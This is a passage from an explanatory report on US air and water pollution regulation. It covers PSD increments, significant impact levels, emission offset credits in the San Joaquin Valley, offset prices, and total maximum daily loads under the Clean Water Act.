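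But the ambient standards would then be the only limit on total pollution in most clean areas, because technology rules limit each plant's emissions but not the number of plants. The Sierra Club challenged that situation in 1972. Congress also listed the programme's first purpose as protecting against harm that may occur even where the air meets every ambient standard.

Oren's criticism of how regulators track the increments is harder to answer. In principle, an increment gives residents a simple way to see how much more pollution their area will accept and judge whether a new plant needs tighter controls. But he argued that the modelling is so complicated and theoretical that the results are "divorced from common perceptions of air quality". Residents can compare a monitor's reading with a published ceiling, but they would need an expert to check a model of changes in emissions since 1988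 that leaves out several categories.

Stensvaag would repair the system by restoring measured baselines and written ceilings. If monitors showed pollution above the ceiling, the state would have to reduce it, whoever had caused it. Oren had pointed out that a permit tells a company in advance which controls it needs, and that the company loses this certainty if the regulator can reopen the permit when later measurements show the model was wrong. Stensvaag agrees that a company that modelled its emissions honestly deserves some protection, but he sees no reason to excuse the next applicant, which has not relied on the old forecast, from starting with the pollution actually in the air.

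The EPA's 2007 proposal aimed to make modelling clearer. The agency had never adopted detailed rules for calculating how much increment a project uses. Regulators relied instead on guidelines and on the 1990 manual, which was still a non-binding draft. They interpreted these documents differently and disagreed about whether the EPA or the states had final authority. A working group of western states and federal land agencies, formed in 2004, had asked for more consistent methods and earlier consultation, partly because the programme made cumulative use of the increments hard to manage.

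The 2007 proposal covered which emissions count, how to estimate them, and which models and weather data to use. The EPA also said that a state could calculate an actual baseline concentration, though in 1983 it had told Florida that a method requiring one was inconsistent with its policy. But the baseline in the proposal would come from a list of emissions and a model, so a state could calculate a ceiling without measuring air quality.

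### Changes in 2026

The EPA's 2026 proposals would change the permit process but not the size of the increments. In May, the EPA (2026) proposed to change the definition of "begin actual construction" so that companies could build the parts of a plant that do not emit pollution before they have a PSD permit. The existing definition covers permanent work on an emitting unit, including its foundations and underground pipes. An earlier start could save months if a permit is slow. But a regulator might then have to decide whether an increment has room for a plant that is already partly built, when refusing the permit or moving the plant would be much more expensive.

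A second proposal, from July, would let states decide whether, when and how far the public takes part in permits for small sources that use increment without a PSD permit (EPA, *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements*, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Parr Brown's *EPA Proposes Changes to Public Participation Requirements for Minor NSR Programs*, existing state programmes would stay as they are until a state asked for a change and the EPA approved it. Public participation in PSD permits would not change. If a state reduced public notice for small sources, residents and later applicants could find it harder to learn how much increment those sources had used.

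The ambient standards, which no area's ceiling can exceed, are also in dispute and can matter more than the increments. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual standard for fine particles from 12 to 9 µg/m³. A Class II area with a baseline of 7 could previously have used its full increment of 4 and reached 11. It now has to stop at 9, so it can use only half of its increment. The EPA has since tried to undo the change, but its first attempt failed in court, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). If a later attempt succeeds, the area will regain the other 2 µg/m³ without any change to its increment.

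## When is a contribution to pollution too small to count?

A company can often get a PSD permit without anyone calculating how much of the increment is left. This happens when the company's own addition is below a significant impact level (SIL), a concentration below which regulators treat a source's modelled contribution as too small to count. Regulators use SILs to check compliance with both the ambient standards and the increments.

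### The de minimis doctrine

In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the D.C. Circuit recognized that the EPA has inherent authority to exempt *de minimis* cases from the Clean Air Act, even where Congress wrote no exemption. An agency that uses this authority has to show that "the burdens of regulation yield a gain of trivial or no value", according to the EPA's April 2018 legal memorandum, *Application of Significant Impact Levels in the Air Quality Demonstration*.

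The test depends on the size of the gain, so an agency cannot use it to drop a requirement merely because the requirement costs more than it achieves. Suppose an air quality study costs a company $200,000 and would prevent $150,000 of harm to health. An agency that weighed costs against benefits would skip the study, but the *de minimis* doctrine would not allow this, because $150,000 of harm is not trivial. The agency could skip the study under the doctrine if it would prevent only $50 of harm.

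The result can also depend on how many cases the agency considers together. Exempting one plant that causes $500 of harm may look trivial, but if 2,000 similar plants qualify for the same exemption, the harm comes to $1 million.

### How regulators use SILs

The Clean Air Act requires an applicant for a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit to show that its emissions "will not cause, or contribute to" pollution above an ambient standard or an increment. The analysis has two stages, and the EPA's *Alternative Demonstration Approach for the 1971 Secondary 3-Hour SO2 NAAQS* (2025) confirms that regulators may use a significant impact level (SIL) in both.

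In the first stage, the company models only its own plant. If the plant's highest predicted impact is below the SIL, the regulator can generally end the analysis there. If not, the company runs a cumulative model, which adds other sources and background pollution. If this model predicts a violation, the regulator checks how much the plant contributes at the place and time of the violation. If that contribution is below the SIL, the plant can still get its permit. Otherwise, the company has to reduce its impact or obtain compensating cuts from other sources.

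For example, the 24-hour ambient standard for fine particles is 35 µg/m³, and the SIL is 1.2 µg/m³. A proposed plant would add up to 3 µg/m³ near its fence, which is above the SIL, so the company has to run the cumulative model. The model predicts 37 µg/m³ at a school a few miles away, including 0.8 from the plant. Because 0.8 is below the SIL, the regulator can approve the plant even though it would slightly worsen a violation of the standard at the school.

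Since 1988 the EPA has advised states to correct violations like the one at the school through their general air quality plans, which can require cuts at existing sources. This makes some sense, because the school's air would be at 36.2 µg/m³ even without the plant. But the plant gets its permit now, and the children get cleaner air only if the state later makes other polluters cut their emissions.

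The current values come from an EPA memorandum, *Supplement to the Guidance on Significant Impact Levels* (Wayland and Mathias, 2024). The EPA's *Significant Impact Levels (SILs) & Cumulative Analyses* still lists it as the latest guidance. Values for fine particles are in µg/m³, and those for ozone, which has no increments, are in parts per billion.

| Pollutant and period | Ambient standard | SIL for the standard | SIL for the Class I increment | SIL for the Class II increment |
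|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, 24 hours | 35 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| Fine particles, year | 9 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Ozone, 8 hours | 70 | 1.0 | – | – |

The 24-hour significant impact level (SIL) for fine particles is about 3% of the ambient standard but 13% of the Class II increment of 9 µg/m³. The annual SIL is about 3% of its increment of 4 µg/m³. The EPA set the Class I SILs by scaling the others down in proportion to the smaller increments for parks.

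### Nine small plants

Suppose nine companies apply to build plants in the same Class II area. Each plant would add at most 1.1 µg/m³ of fine particles over 24 hours, which is below the SIL, so no company has to run a cumulative model. If all nine plumes reach their peak at the same spot on the same day, they add 9.9 µg/m³ there and exceed the increment of 9 µg/m³.

One reply is that the plants' peaks rarely coincide. A west wind carries pollution from a plant on the western edge of a town into the centre, but carries pollution from a plant on the eastern edge out over the fields. The EPA also allows one day a year above a 24-hour increment at each location, so the plumes would have to coincide on at least two days to break the limit. On both days, the nine plants would have to contribute, on average, more than 91% of their own peaks at the same spot. That is unlikely unless the plants are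 very close together or share a narrow valley.

The reply weakens as the number of plants grows. Twenty such plants would exceed the increment if their contributions at one spot averaged more than 41% of their peaks. Timing also matters less for the annual increment, because pollution from different days all counts toward the annual average.

A single plant can cause the same problem if other sources have already used most of the increment. Suppose larger plants and traffic have used 8.5 of the 9 µg/m³ at one spot. A tenth company's plant, with a peak of 1.1, would push the total over 9 if it added just over 0.5 there on the same days, which is less than half its peak. Because the plant's peak is below the SIL, the company would not have to run the model that would reveal this. Even if the company ran it, the regulator could excuse the plant in the second stage.

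A later applicant with a larger plant might discover the problem, because its cumulative model would have to include the earlier plants. Air monitoring probably wouldn't reveal it, since Stensvaag found that regulators rarely use monitors to check increments.

Nobody has published a count of how often this happens. In its 2018 *Guidance on Significant Impact Levels for Ozone and Fine Particles*, the EPA said it would ask regulators how often a significant impact level had made "a critical difference" to their conclusion about a plant, which suggests that the EPA did not know.

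Indirect evidence suggests that most areas are well within their increments. Oren (2018), in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration*, found virtually no evidence that the increments interfered with growth in clean areas. An EPA official had told him that increments caused problems in some cases, but companies usually overcame them. However, regulators would also refuse few permits if their test excused small contributors, so a lack of refusals does not show that every area has stayed within its increment.

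### Sierra Club v. EPA

In 2010 the EPA wrote SILs for fine particles into its permit regulations. Under the new rule, a plant whose impact was below the SIL automatically passed the test. In the notice explaining the rule, the EPA warned regulators against relying on a SIL where much of the standard or increment was already "known to be consumed". But the rule did not allow a regulator facing the tenth company's application to follow that warning.

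The Sierra Club sued, and the EPA conceded that the rule was flawed. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit struck down the SIL provisions, although an industry group had asked it to keep them. The court objected that the provisions automatically exempted plants even where the Act might require a fuller analysis. It left the EPA free to write a new rule with SILs, as long as companies could not use them to evade the Act. The court also struck down a related exemption from air monitoring, which the EPA had continued to defend.

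Another regulation with similar numbers survived because it only defines when a plant does contribute to a violation. A plant counts as contributing if it adds more than 1.2 µg/m³ over 24 hours at a place that violates the standard. The regulation does not treat a plant that adds less as harmless.

In May 2014 the EPA advised regulators to use the 2010 SILs only where the gap between existing pollution and the ambient standard was larger than the SIL. Suppose existing pollution at one site is 34.8 µg/m³ and the 24-hour standard is 35. The gap of 0.2 is smaller than the SIL of 1.2, so a plant that would add 1.0 could not rely on the SIL and would need a fuller analysis.

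This check is simple for an ambient standard, because a monitor can measure how polluted the air already is. To find out how much of an increment is left, a regulator usually needs the cumulative modeling that the SIL was meant to avoid. A warning about increments "known to be consumed" therefore offers little protection where nobody has done that modeling recently.

The EPA began work on a replacement rule but decided to gain experience with non-binding guidance first, which it issued in 2018. Regulators may use the guidance's values, choose others, or require a cumulative model from a plant below the SIL. They must justify any SIL they use in the record for each permit. The guidance restores the discretion missing from the 2010 rule, but a regulator still needs some reason to suspect a problem before asking for more analysis.

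The Sierra Club challenged the guidance in court too, and the EPA (2019) filed a brief defending it. Iowa's environmental agency had planned to adopt the new values for its own permits but delayed doing so (Iowa DNR, *DNR to Delay Implementation of Revised PM2.5 SILs*). The EPA kept the guidance and updated it in 2024.

### Deriving a SIL from natural variation

The EPA's first SILs, from 1978, were related to the increments that Congress had set for national parks and other Class I areas. The 24-hour SIL for sulphur dioxide is 5 µg/m³, the same as the entire Class I increment for that pollutant. A plant outside these areas could therefore add nearly as much as all new sources together may add in a park, and regulators would still treat its contribution as insignificant. In 2010 the EPA calculated SILs for fine particles by scaling down those for coarser particles.

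The 2018 guidance introduced a statistical method. Air quality varies with the weather and with how hard nearby plants are running, so a monitor's results would differ somewhat from year to year even if nobody built anything new. The EPA reasoned that an addition to pollution well within this variation is not meaningful.

Regulators compare each ambient standard with a monitor's "design value", a statistic usually based on three years of readings. To estimate how much this value varies by chance, the EPA creates many artificial versions of each year by sampling the monitor's readings at random. Wayland and Mathias used 20,000 versions of each year and got one estimate of the design value from each set. They then found the range containing the middle half of the estimates, the 50% confidence interval, and expressed the distance from the actual value to the edge of this range as a percentage.

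The EPA takes the median percentage across the country's monitors, about 500 of which measured fine particles, and averages it over three recent periods. For annual fine particles, the result is 1.40% of the ambient standard of 9 µg/m³, which the EPA rounds to 0.13 µg/m³. For the 24-hour standard of 35 µg/m³, the result is 4.62%, or about 1.6 µg/m³. But the surviving regulation already treats anything above 1.2 µg/m³ as significant, so the EPA recommends 1.2.

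The data do not determine which confidence interval to use. With the same formula and other intervals that the EPA calculated, the SILs for fine particles would be:

| Confidence interval | Annual SIL (µg/m³) | 24-hour SIL (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 68% | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 0.22 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 0.37 | 4.7 |

The EPA wanted an interval below 68%, because a change beyond that range could count as statistically significant. It also wanted a SIL large enough to let many companies skip the cumulative model. It chose 50% to balance the two aims and described this as a policy judgement.

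The larger difficulty is that natural variation both raises and lowers pollution, while a new plant only raises it. A person's weight may vary by half a kilogram from day to day, so a gain of 200 grams is hard to detect on a bathroom scale. But someone who gains 200 grams every month will be 2.4 kilograms heavier after a year. Similarly, ten plants may each add too little pollution to distinguish from variation caused by the weather, yet together raise the average by a measurable amount.

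The method also measures how detectable a change is, not how much harm it does. If air quality becomes more variable, the calculated SIL rises. The 24-hour result rose from 1.5 µg/m³ in the 2018 calculation to 1.6 in the 2024 one. Wayland and Mathias thought an unusual event, possibly a natural one, had contributed to the greater variability. Only the regulatory limit of 1.2 µg/m³ kept the increase from raising the recommended SIL.

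Health evidence affects the SIL only through the ambient standard. When the EPA lowered the annual standard for fine particles from 12 to 9 µg/m³ in 2024, the SIL fell from 0.2 to 0.13. If the agency succeeds in restoring the old standard, the same percentage would give a SIL of 0.17.

The EPA considers the statistical method good enough to make the 2014 check on the remaining gap unnecessary. Under the 2018 guidance, the plant that would raise pollution from 34.8 to 35.8 µg/m³ can generally rely on the SIL. The EPA argues that the plant would not cause the violation, because the air might have varied by that much anyway. Someone looking only at the monitor might be unable to tell whether the plant or the weather was responsible. But regulators decide on the permit using a model, and in the model the violation disappears without the plant. A better statistical estimate of natural variation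 does not create any more room under the standard.

### What "contribute" means

Between 2006 and 2012, the EPA defended SILs partly as a *de minimis* exemption under *Alabama Power*. In its 2018 legal memorandum, it relied instead on the meaning of "cause, or contribute to". On this reading, a company still has to meet the Act's requirement by modeling its plant, and a result below the SIL shows that the plant does not contribute to a violation. The EPA therefore only has to justify the SIL as a level below which an impact is not meaningful, and no longer has to prove that a fuller analysis would bring only a trivial gain.

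The EPA notes that the Act does not define "contribute" and that dictionaries disagree about its meaning. In a 2009 case about which counties belong in a nonattainment area, the D.C. Circuit found the word ambiguous and let the agency decide how large a contribution had to be to count. In 2000, another appeals court had ruled that the EPA could approve a source without a cumulative analysis if its sulphur dioxide contribution was below the SIL.

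The EPA also has a practical argument for some threshold. A computer model can predict that a plant will raise pollution a hundred miles away by 0.0001 µg/m³. If every such trace counted as a contribution, one existing violation could block every new plant whose plume reached the area. Congress wanted the PSD programme to prevent significant deterioration while allowing economic growth, so it probably did not intend that result.

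This is a good argument for having a threshold, but not for using the same one everywhere. A plant that adds 1.0 µg/m³ to air that is already at 20 µg/m³ leaves the area far below the 24-hour standard, but the same plant can cause a violation where the air is at 34.8. A regulator could ignore trace amounts in both places and still require a cumulative model in the second.

Critics can also argue from the wording of the Act. Congress used "significantly" with "contribute" in some other provisions but not in the test for PSD permits, which suggests that a smaller addition should count under the PSD test. The EPA acknowledges that the provisions with "significantly" may require a larger contribution. It therefore avoids calling the SIL a test of "significant contribution", a phrase it had used in an unfinished 1996 proposal, and says that "significant impact" means only an impact that is more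 than negligible. However, its 24-hour SIL for fine particles treats an addition of up to 13% of an area's increment as negligible.

### Using SILs for other decisions

The EPA bases significant impact levels (SILs) on its reading of one section of the Clean Air Act, so they may be a poor guide to decisions under other laws. In *Healthy Gulf v. FERC* (2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected FERC's attempt to use a SIL to dismiss a gas project's cumulative nitrogen dioxide effects under NEPA. A plant that adds little enough pollution to pass a permit test can still be one of many that together make the air unhealthy.

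The PSD programme also requires every plant that needs a PSD permit to use the best available control technology, even if the plant's predicted impact is below every SIL. Oren cites an EPA ruling that regulators cannot weaken this requirement just because a plant is unlikely to affect air quality. He sees such technology rules largely as insurance in case a plant is later found to cause harm. The rules also reduce the total pollution from many individually insignificant plants, because each plant has to limit its emissions whether or not anyone can detect its contribution.

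In nonattainment areas, the Act in effect treats every new major source as contributing to the existing violation. The company has to offset its entire increase in emissions, and regulators do not compare the source's impact with a SIL.

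## How can a new source be allowed where the air is already too dirty?

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required states to meet the main ambient standards within three years, or at most five, after the EPA approved their plans. By the mid-1970s it was clear that many areas would miss the deadline. New plants in those areas would add pollution to air that was already over the legal limits, but if the EPA refused to allow them, industry there could not grow until other polluters cut their emissions.

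In late 1976 the EPA published a ruling that let companies build large plants in areas where the air was already too dirty, on certain conditions, mainly that they offset the new plant's emissions with cuts elsewhere. Congress wrote the programme into the Clean Air Act in 1977, as the National Academies recount.

### The conditions for a permit

A large new plant in a nonattainment area has to achieve the "lowest achievable emission rate", which is the stricter of two limits (Garrett and Winner, *New and Modified Sources*, 1992). The first is the tightest limit in any state's plan for that type of plant, unless the applicant shows that nobody could meet it. The second is the tightest limit that any such plant has met in practice. Cost matters less than it does in the choice of technology for clean areas. The company's other large plants in the state also have to comply with the Act or be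 on a schedule to do so. Since 1990, the regulator has also had to find that the project's benefits significantly outweigh its environmental and social costs.

The company then has to offset whatever the plant will still emit with cuts in the same pollutant, normally from the same nonattainment area. The cuts can come from another area only if its air is classified as at least equally bad and its pollution contributes to the violation in the plant's area.

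Industrial plants emit little ozone directly. It forms in sunlight from nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds (VOCs), so companies offset those instead. The Act sorts ozone nonattainment areas into five classes by severity. In the more severe classes, the rules cover smaller plants and require more offsets.

| Ozone classification | Smallest plant covered (tons a year) | Offset ratio | Cuts needed for a 100-ton plant |
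|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 100 | 1.1 to 1 | 110 |
| Moderate | 100 | 1.15 to 1 | 115 |
| Serious | 50 | 1.2 to 1 | 120 |
| Severe | 25 | 1.3 to 1 | 130 |
| Extreme | 10 | 1.5 to 1 | 150 |

In severe and extreme areas, the ratio drops to 1.2 to 1 if the state requires the best available control technology at all existing major sources.

Suppose a company in a severe area wants to build a plant that will emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. At a ratio of 1.3 to 1, it has to secure 130 tons of cuts, so the area's recorded emissions fall by 30 tons. The extra 30 tons also allow for some error. If the cuts are actually only 100 tons, total emissions stay level, but if they are only 80, emissions rise by 20.

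Plants below the threshold need no offsets under the federal rules. In an extreme area, ten new plants that each emit 9 tons a year could add 90 tons a year without any offsetting cuts, unless state or local rules are stricter.

### What counts as a reduction

A company that cuts its emissions by more than the law requires can apply for an emission reduction credit. It can then use the credit for its own expansion, sell it, or bank it for later. Regulators are supposed to grant a credit only if the cut is surplus, permanent, quantifiable and enforceable.

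The most detailed public check of these tests comes from the San Joaquin Valley in California, which has some of the dirtiest air in the United States. In 2018 Earthworks, an environmental group, claimed that many of the local air district's credits appeared invalid. The California Air Resources Board, the state regulator, then examined 52 of the 1,358 projects in the district's bank. Its *Review of the San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District Emission Reduction* (2020) reported problems with all four tests. The Board's staff included every project Earthworks had criticized and chose the rest at random from a range of places, industries and dates. The share of faulty projects is therefore probably higher in the sample than in the whole bank.

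A cut is surplus if no law or plan already requires it. The district once gave a refinery credit for cuts from controls that its own permit required. The district's rule allowed this at the time, although state and federal law did not. The district also gave an oil mill credit for closing its seed-processing equipment. When the mill applied, the EPA had already proposed tighter limits for that kind of equipment. The district issued the credit in March 2001, and the EPA adopted the limits in April. About 80% of the credited cut, or 280,000 pounds of VOCs a year, was then no longer surplus.

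Closing a plant may not reduce emissions permanently if its work moves to another plant. The district gives no credit for closing a petrol station, because drivers will fill up nearby. But it gave credits in six projects involving cotton gins, which separate cotton fibre from seed, without properly explaining why other gins would not take over the work. Some of the gins had a competitor within a few miles. The district pointed out, and the state's staff agreed, that the Valley was growing less cotton, but the remaining work can still move to another gin when one closes.

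To calculate how much a plant has cut its emissions, the regulator needs records of what it used to emit. In 27 of the 52 projects, the files lacked documents that an outsider would need to check the calculation. For a closed sugar factory, the applicant's consultant provided the output and fuel figures with no supporting records. Missing documents make an error hard to find, though they do not prove that a credit is too large.

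A regulator usually makes an emissions cut enforceable by lowering the limit in a plant's permit or cancelling the permit. This is harder with small sources such as farm engines, some of which need no permit. The district also counted cuts from farmers who had replaced diesel irrigation pumps with electric ones, but the state's staff could not establish that all of those cuts were permanent and enforceable.

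### Credit for cuts that have already happened

Even a real cut can be a poor offset if it happened long ago. Suppose a factory closes in 1990 and its owner banks 130 tons of credits. In 2015 another company uses them to open a plant that emits 100 tons. On paper, emissions fall by 30 tons. But the old factory has been shut for 25 years, so the local air now receives 100 tons more pollution than it did the year before.

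Banking is easier to defend if the state's clean-air plan treats the 130 tons as if the old factory still emitted them, because the state then has to find other cuts to meet the standard. The district argued that its plans do allow for growth. Banking also gives owners a reason to close dirty equipment early instead of keeping it until they need an offset. But regulators might count the same closure twice, once as progress towards clean air and again as permission for a new plant.

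Federal rules reduce this danger by revaluing a credit when a company uses it. For example, a boiler that emits 1 ton of nitrogen oxides a year closes, and its owner banks a 1-ton credit. Ten years later, a new rule requires all such boilers to halve their emissions. The credit is now worth half a ton, because the old boiler would have emitted only that much under the new rule.

The San Joaquin Valley district instead let credits keep their original value. The California Air Resources Board had supported this in 1993, arguing that no sensible company would buy a credit that might become worthless at an unforeseeable time. By 2019 the bank held credits for about 5,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about 85% of them from cuts made more than 20 years earlier. The district estimated in 2016 that its nitrogen oxide credits would be worth only about 18% of their face value under the federal method,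 so a credit that the district let a company use to cover 100 tons of new pollution would cover only about 18 tons.

The EPA accepted the district's approach in 1999 on condition that the district show every year that its programme as a whole required at least as many offsets as the federal one. At first this was fairly easy, because the district also required offsets from smaller plants that the federal rules didn't cover. But in 2010 the Valley's ozone classification changed from severe to extreme, and the federal rules began to cover those plants too. The San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District's *Draft Staff Report* (2016) shows that the district was already looking for ways to avoid failing the annual test for nitrogen oxides.

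The district had been filling the gap with cuts from outside its credit bank. The electric pumps and "orphan shutdowns", closed plants whose owners had never claimed credit, together supplied 75% of the nitrogen oxide cuts in the district's annual reports from 2010 to 2018. The California Air Resources Board found that the district had overstated the cuts from ten of the eleven orphan shutdowns it examined. For the pumps, the district had assumed that the old diesel engines ran at full load, while state guidelines recommended assuming 65%. If emissions rise in proportion to load, a recorded cut of 100 tons would be only 65 tons under the state's assumption.

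The district agreed to correct these calculations but defended the programme. It pointed out that a company needs both credits and the best available controls, and must also show that its plant will not cause a significant health risk. It had published its evaluations for years, and state and federal regulators had reviewed them without objecting that they lacked transparency. The district also left some of its own stricter rules for small plants out of the annual comparison. An error in the accounts therefore does not prove that the programme as a whole produced dirtier air than the federal rules would have.

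But the annual test soon failed. According to the San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District's *Annual Offset Equivalency Report*, credits for nitrogen oxides and VOCs had to be surplus at the time of use from 17 September 2020. In February 2022 the district's board also withdrew the nitrogen oxide part of its latest report. The district's *2020-21 Annual Offset Equivalency Report* explains that major new plants and expansions now had to supply the full federal amount of nitrogen oxide offsets, as they already did for VOCs.

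The EPA also proposed to disapprove the system the district used for its annual comparison. In May 2023 environmental justice groups sued. CVAQC's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the district failed to apply the automatic remedies or correct its annual reports.

The South Coast district, which covers much of the Los Angeles area, has had similar disputes over credits it keeps in its own accounts. In *California Communities Against Toxics v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court reviewed the EPA's approval of a transfer of such credits to a new power station near Palm Springs. The EPA conceded that its reasons were flawed. The judges sent the approval back to the agency but left it in force, partly because they feared that stopping construction would lead to blackouts. A court has less freedom to reject offsets once the plant that relies on them is being built.

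### What offset prices suggest about regulation

Companies buy offset credits from one another, so the prices may show how much it costs to cut pollution. A new plant should remove another ton itself if that costs less than buying a credit, and an existing plant should remove another ton if it can sell the credit for more than the cut costs. *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2025) uses this reasoning to compare the cost of removing one more ton with the benefit.

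They collected records of individual sales in California and Texas and bought average prices for 14 other states and Washington, DC, from a broker. Their data cover 42 markets, home to about 60% of the people in areas with offset markets during the period. Most credits last indefinitely, so they used the prices of short-term credits to work out what one year's worth would cost. They used an air quality model to estimate the benefit of removing a ton of pollution in each place. Most of the benefit comes from fewer early deaths, each valued at $8.8 million.

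Between 2010 and 2019, removing a ton of nitrogen oxides brought average benefits of $42,000 to $50,000, depending on how Shapiro and Walker weighted the markets. The average offset price was only $1,100 to $4,300. For VOCs, the benefits were 9 to 29 times the price. They conclude that regulation in most markets is much too lenient, because further cuts would cost far less than the harm they prevent.

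Houston's VOC market was the exception. Cheap natural gas had attracted petrochemical plants, and offset prices rose from under $1,000 a ton before 2010 to more than $10,000. The estimated benefit of removing a ton was about half the average price, which suggests that regulation there may be too strict.

The general result does not depend much on the value placed on a life. Benefits would equal offset prices only if that value fell to $0.5 million for nitrogen oxides or $1.1 million for VOCs. Most of the conclusions also held under other air quality models.

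Offset prices may not measure the cost of cutting pollution. New plants must already use the strictest controls, so removing one more ton may cost them far more than buying a credit. The price then mainly reflects the sellers' costs. But a factory that closed in 1985 because it was losing money spent nothing on cutting pollution to earn its credits, and a large stock of such credits can keep the price below the cost of any new cut.

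Shapiro and Walker write that doubts about whether cuts are surplus "have not been prominent" in these markets, where they consider enforcement tight. The California review gives reason for more doubt, at least in the San Joaquin Valley. Across the West, benefits were about 5 to 8 times offset prices, so prices would have to understate costs by a similar factor to overturn the conclusion. The gap was much wider in the Northeast, where the benefits for nitrogen oxides were about $44,000 and the offset price was $600.

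### Have offsets made the air cleaner?

The air in most places has improved greatly. Shapiro and Walker note that US levels of some pollutants have fallen by more than 90% since 1970. The California Air Resources Board also found substantial improvement in the San Joaquin Valley, but the standards have become stricter. In July 2022, the EPA still classified the Valley as extreme for three ozone standards and serious for three fine particle standards (EPA 2022).

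Offsets can explain only a small part of this improvement. Factories and other fixed sources produce about 15% of the Valley's nitrogen oxides, and the Board credits the decline in their emissions to more than 150 district rules for particular equipment and industries. These rules apply to existing plants, whereas offsets are required only when someone builds or expands. Even if every credit is sound, a new plant that emits 100 tons and offsets them at the highest ratio reduces total emissions by only 50 tons.

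Neither the California review nor Shapiro and Walker estimated how much offsets have improved air quality. To do so, a researcher would need to know which plants companies would have built without the rule, and where. Oren reports that the stricter rules in dirty areas have pushed development into clean ones, so some of the pollution that a nonattainment area avoids may appear elsewhere. Strict rules for new plants can also encourage companies to keep old ones running. Oren thinks this effect has largely ended for power stations, because other laws now require controls on the old ones too, but its size in other industries is unknown.

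The San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District still reports on its offsets every year, most recently in its *2024-2025 SJVAPCD Annual Offset Equivalency Report to the U.S. EPA*. Elsewhere, the need for offsets may depend on the EPA's attempt to restore the old annual standard for fine particles. A county at 10 µg/m³ fails the current standard of 9 but would meet the old one of 12. If the EPA succeeds, a company building a large plant there would need to keep the plant's fine-particle pollution within an increment instead of buying offsets for it, even though the county's air would be no cleaner.

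## What happens when a pollution budget is divided among many sources?

An air pollution offset covers only a new plant's emissions and requires nothing from the area's other polluters. A provision of the Clean Water Act of 1972 covers old and new sources together. When a river or lake fails a water quality standard, the state must calculate how much of the pollutant it can receive and still meet the standard. The state must then divide this amount, called the total maximum daily load (TMDL), among the sources.

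States first decide what a water body is for, such as drinking, swimming or supporting trout, and set standards to match. They then monitor their waters and list the ones that fail. For each pollutant that causes a failure, the state sends a TMDL to the EPA. If the EPA rejects it, the agency has 30 days to write its own.

States mostly ignored this duty for two decades. Lawsuits then forced them and the EPA to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2013) counted 122 TMDLs by 1996 and more than 49,000 by 2012.

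### How the budget adds up

A TMDL is a sum:

Total load = allocations to permitted point sources + allocations to diffuse sources and natural background + margin of safety

A point source, such as a factory or a sewage plant, discharges through a pipe or another distinct outlet. Diffuse, or nonpoint, pollution comes from a wide area, as when rain washes fertilizer off fields. The margin of safety allows for uncertainty about how the load affects the water.

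Suppose a river can receive 100 pounds of phosphorus a day and still meet its standard, but it now receives 140. The state might divide the load as follows.

| Source | Pounds a day now | Pounds a day allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage plant | 40 | 24 |
| Factory | 20 | 11 |
| Future permitted sources | 0 | 5 |
| Farms | 70 | 40 |
| Natural background | 10 | 10 |
| Margin of safety | – | 10 |
| Total | 140 | 100 |

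Permitted sources get 40 pounds, diffuse sources and background get 50, and the state holds back 10. Scientists can estimate the 100-pound total once the state has set the standard, but they cannot say who should make the cuts. The state could ask the farms to cut more and the sewage plant to cut less, and it has to weigh cost and fairness to decide.

Because the calculation starts from the total, a project isn't automatically allowed just because it is small. A new factory that would add 4 pounds needs a share of the 100 pounds. Once companies have used the 5 pounds set aside for future sources, the factory can get a share only if another source gives up part of its own.

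### Farms have targets but few permits

The Clean Water Act requires a permit for every point source, and each permit must be consistent with the TMDL. Congress exempted most farm runoff from this requirement, although large animal feedlots need permits. A few states regulate some diffuse pollution, but most rely on grants and persuasion to get farmers to fence cattle out of streams or plant strips of grass along the banks.

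In the river example, suppose the sewage plant and the factory meet their limits, but the farms cut their phosphorus only from 70 pounds to 65. The river then receives 110 pounds a day, which is still over its limit of 100. To reach 100 without further cuts from the farms, the state would have to hold the sewage plant and the factory to a combined 25 pounds instead of 35, and give up its margin of safety and the room for future sources.

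In some waters, even closing every permitted source would not bring pollution within the budget. One California TMDL described by GAO allowed 14 pounds of nitrogen a day, 5.5 from point sources and 8.5 from diffuse sources. The diffuse sources alone were discharging about 84 pounds a day, six times the total allowed.

In its guidance, the EPA tries to deal with this by asking for "reasonable assurances" that diffuse sources will make their cuts. But the guidance does not specify what counts as an assurance, and most EPA regional offices told GAO that they asked for little or no evidence. The New England office was stricter and withdrew its approval of a TMDL for Lake Champlain in Vermont. It expected states to estimate the reduction from each project and to have regulations or other means of securing it.

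In 2000 the EPA issued a rule that would have required such assurances, along with a list of specific actions, a schedule and a monitoring plan. Congress barred the agency from spending money on the rule for two years, and the EPA withdrew it in 2002.

### What happened to older TMDLs

To find out whether TMDLs were working, GAO randomly sampled 191 of the nearly 35,000 that the EPA had approved by the end of 2007. It asked the state official responsible for each one what had happened since, and received 177 replies.

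Where officials knew the outcome, they reported that permitted sources had met their targets in 83% of TMDLs, but diffuse sources in only 20%. They did not know the outcome for 36% of the TMDLs covering permitted sources and 48% of those covering diffuse ones, so they could confirm that diffuse sources had met their targets in only about a tenth of cases. They expected 13% of the waters with TMDLs for diffuse pollution to meet their standards within five years.

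The officials considered willing landowners helpful for 98% of the TMDLs and adequate funding helpful for 94%, but only 36% of the TMDLs had willing landowners and only 14% had adequate funding.

GAO also asked three scientists to examine 25 of the TMDLs in detail, with two reviewing each. They found that 17 did not show that addressing the named pollutant would make the water fit for its intended use. For example, a plan for a Maryland watershed with active and abandoned mines dealt with acidic water but did not address the damage that mining had probably done to the stream bed, so fish might not return even if the acidity fell to the target. Twelve of the 25 plans had little or no information about who had to do what. The sample is too small to represent the whole country, but GAO chose it at random rather than picking the worst plans.

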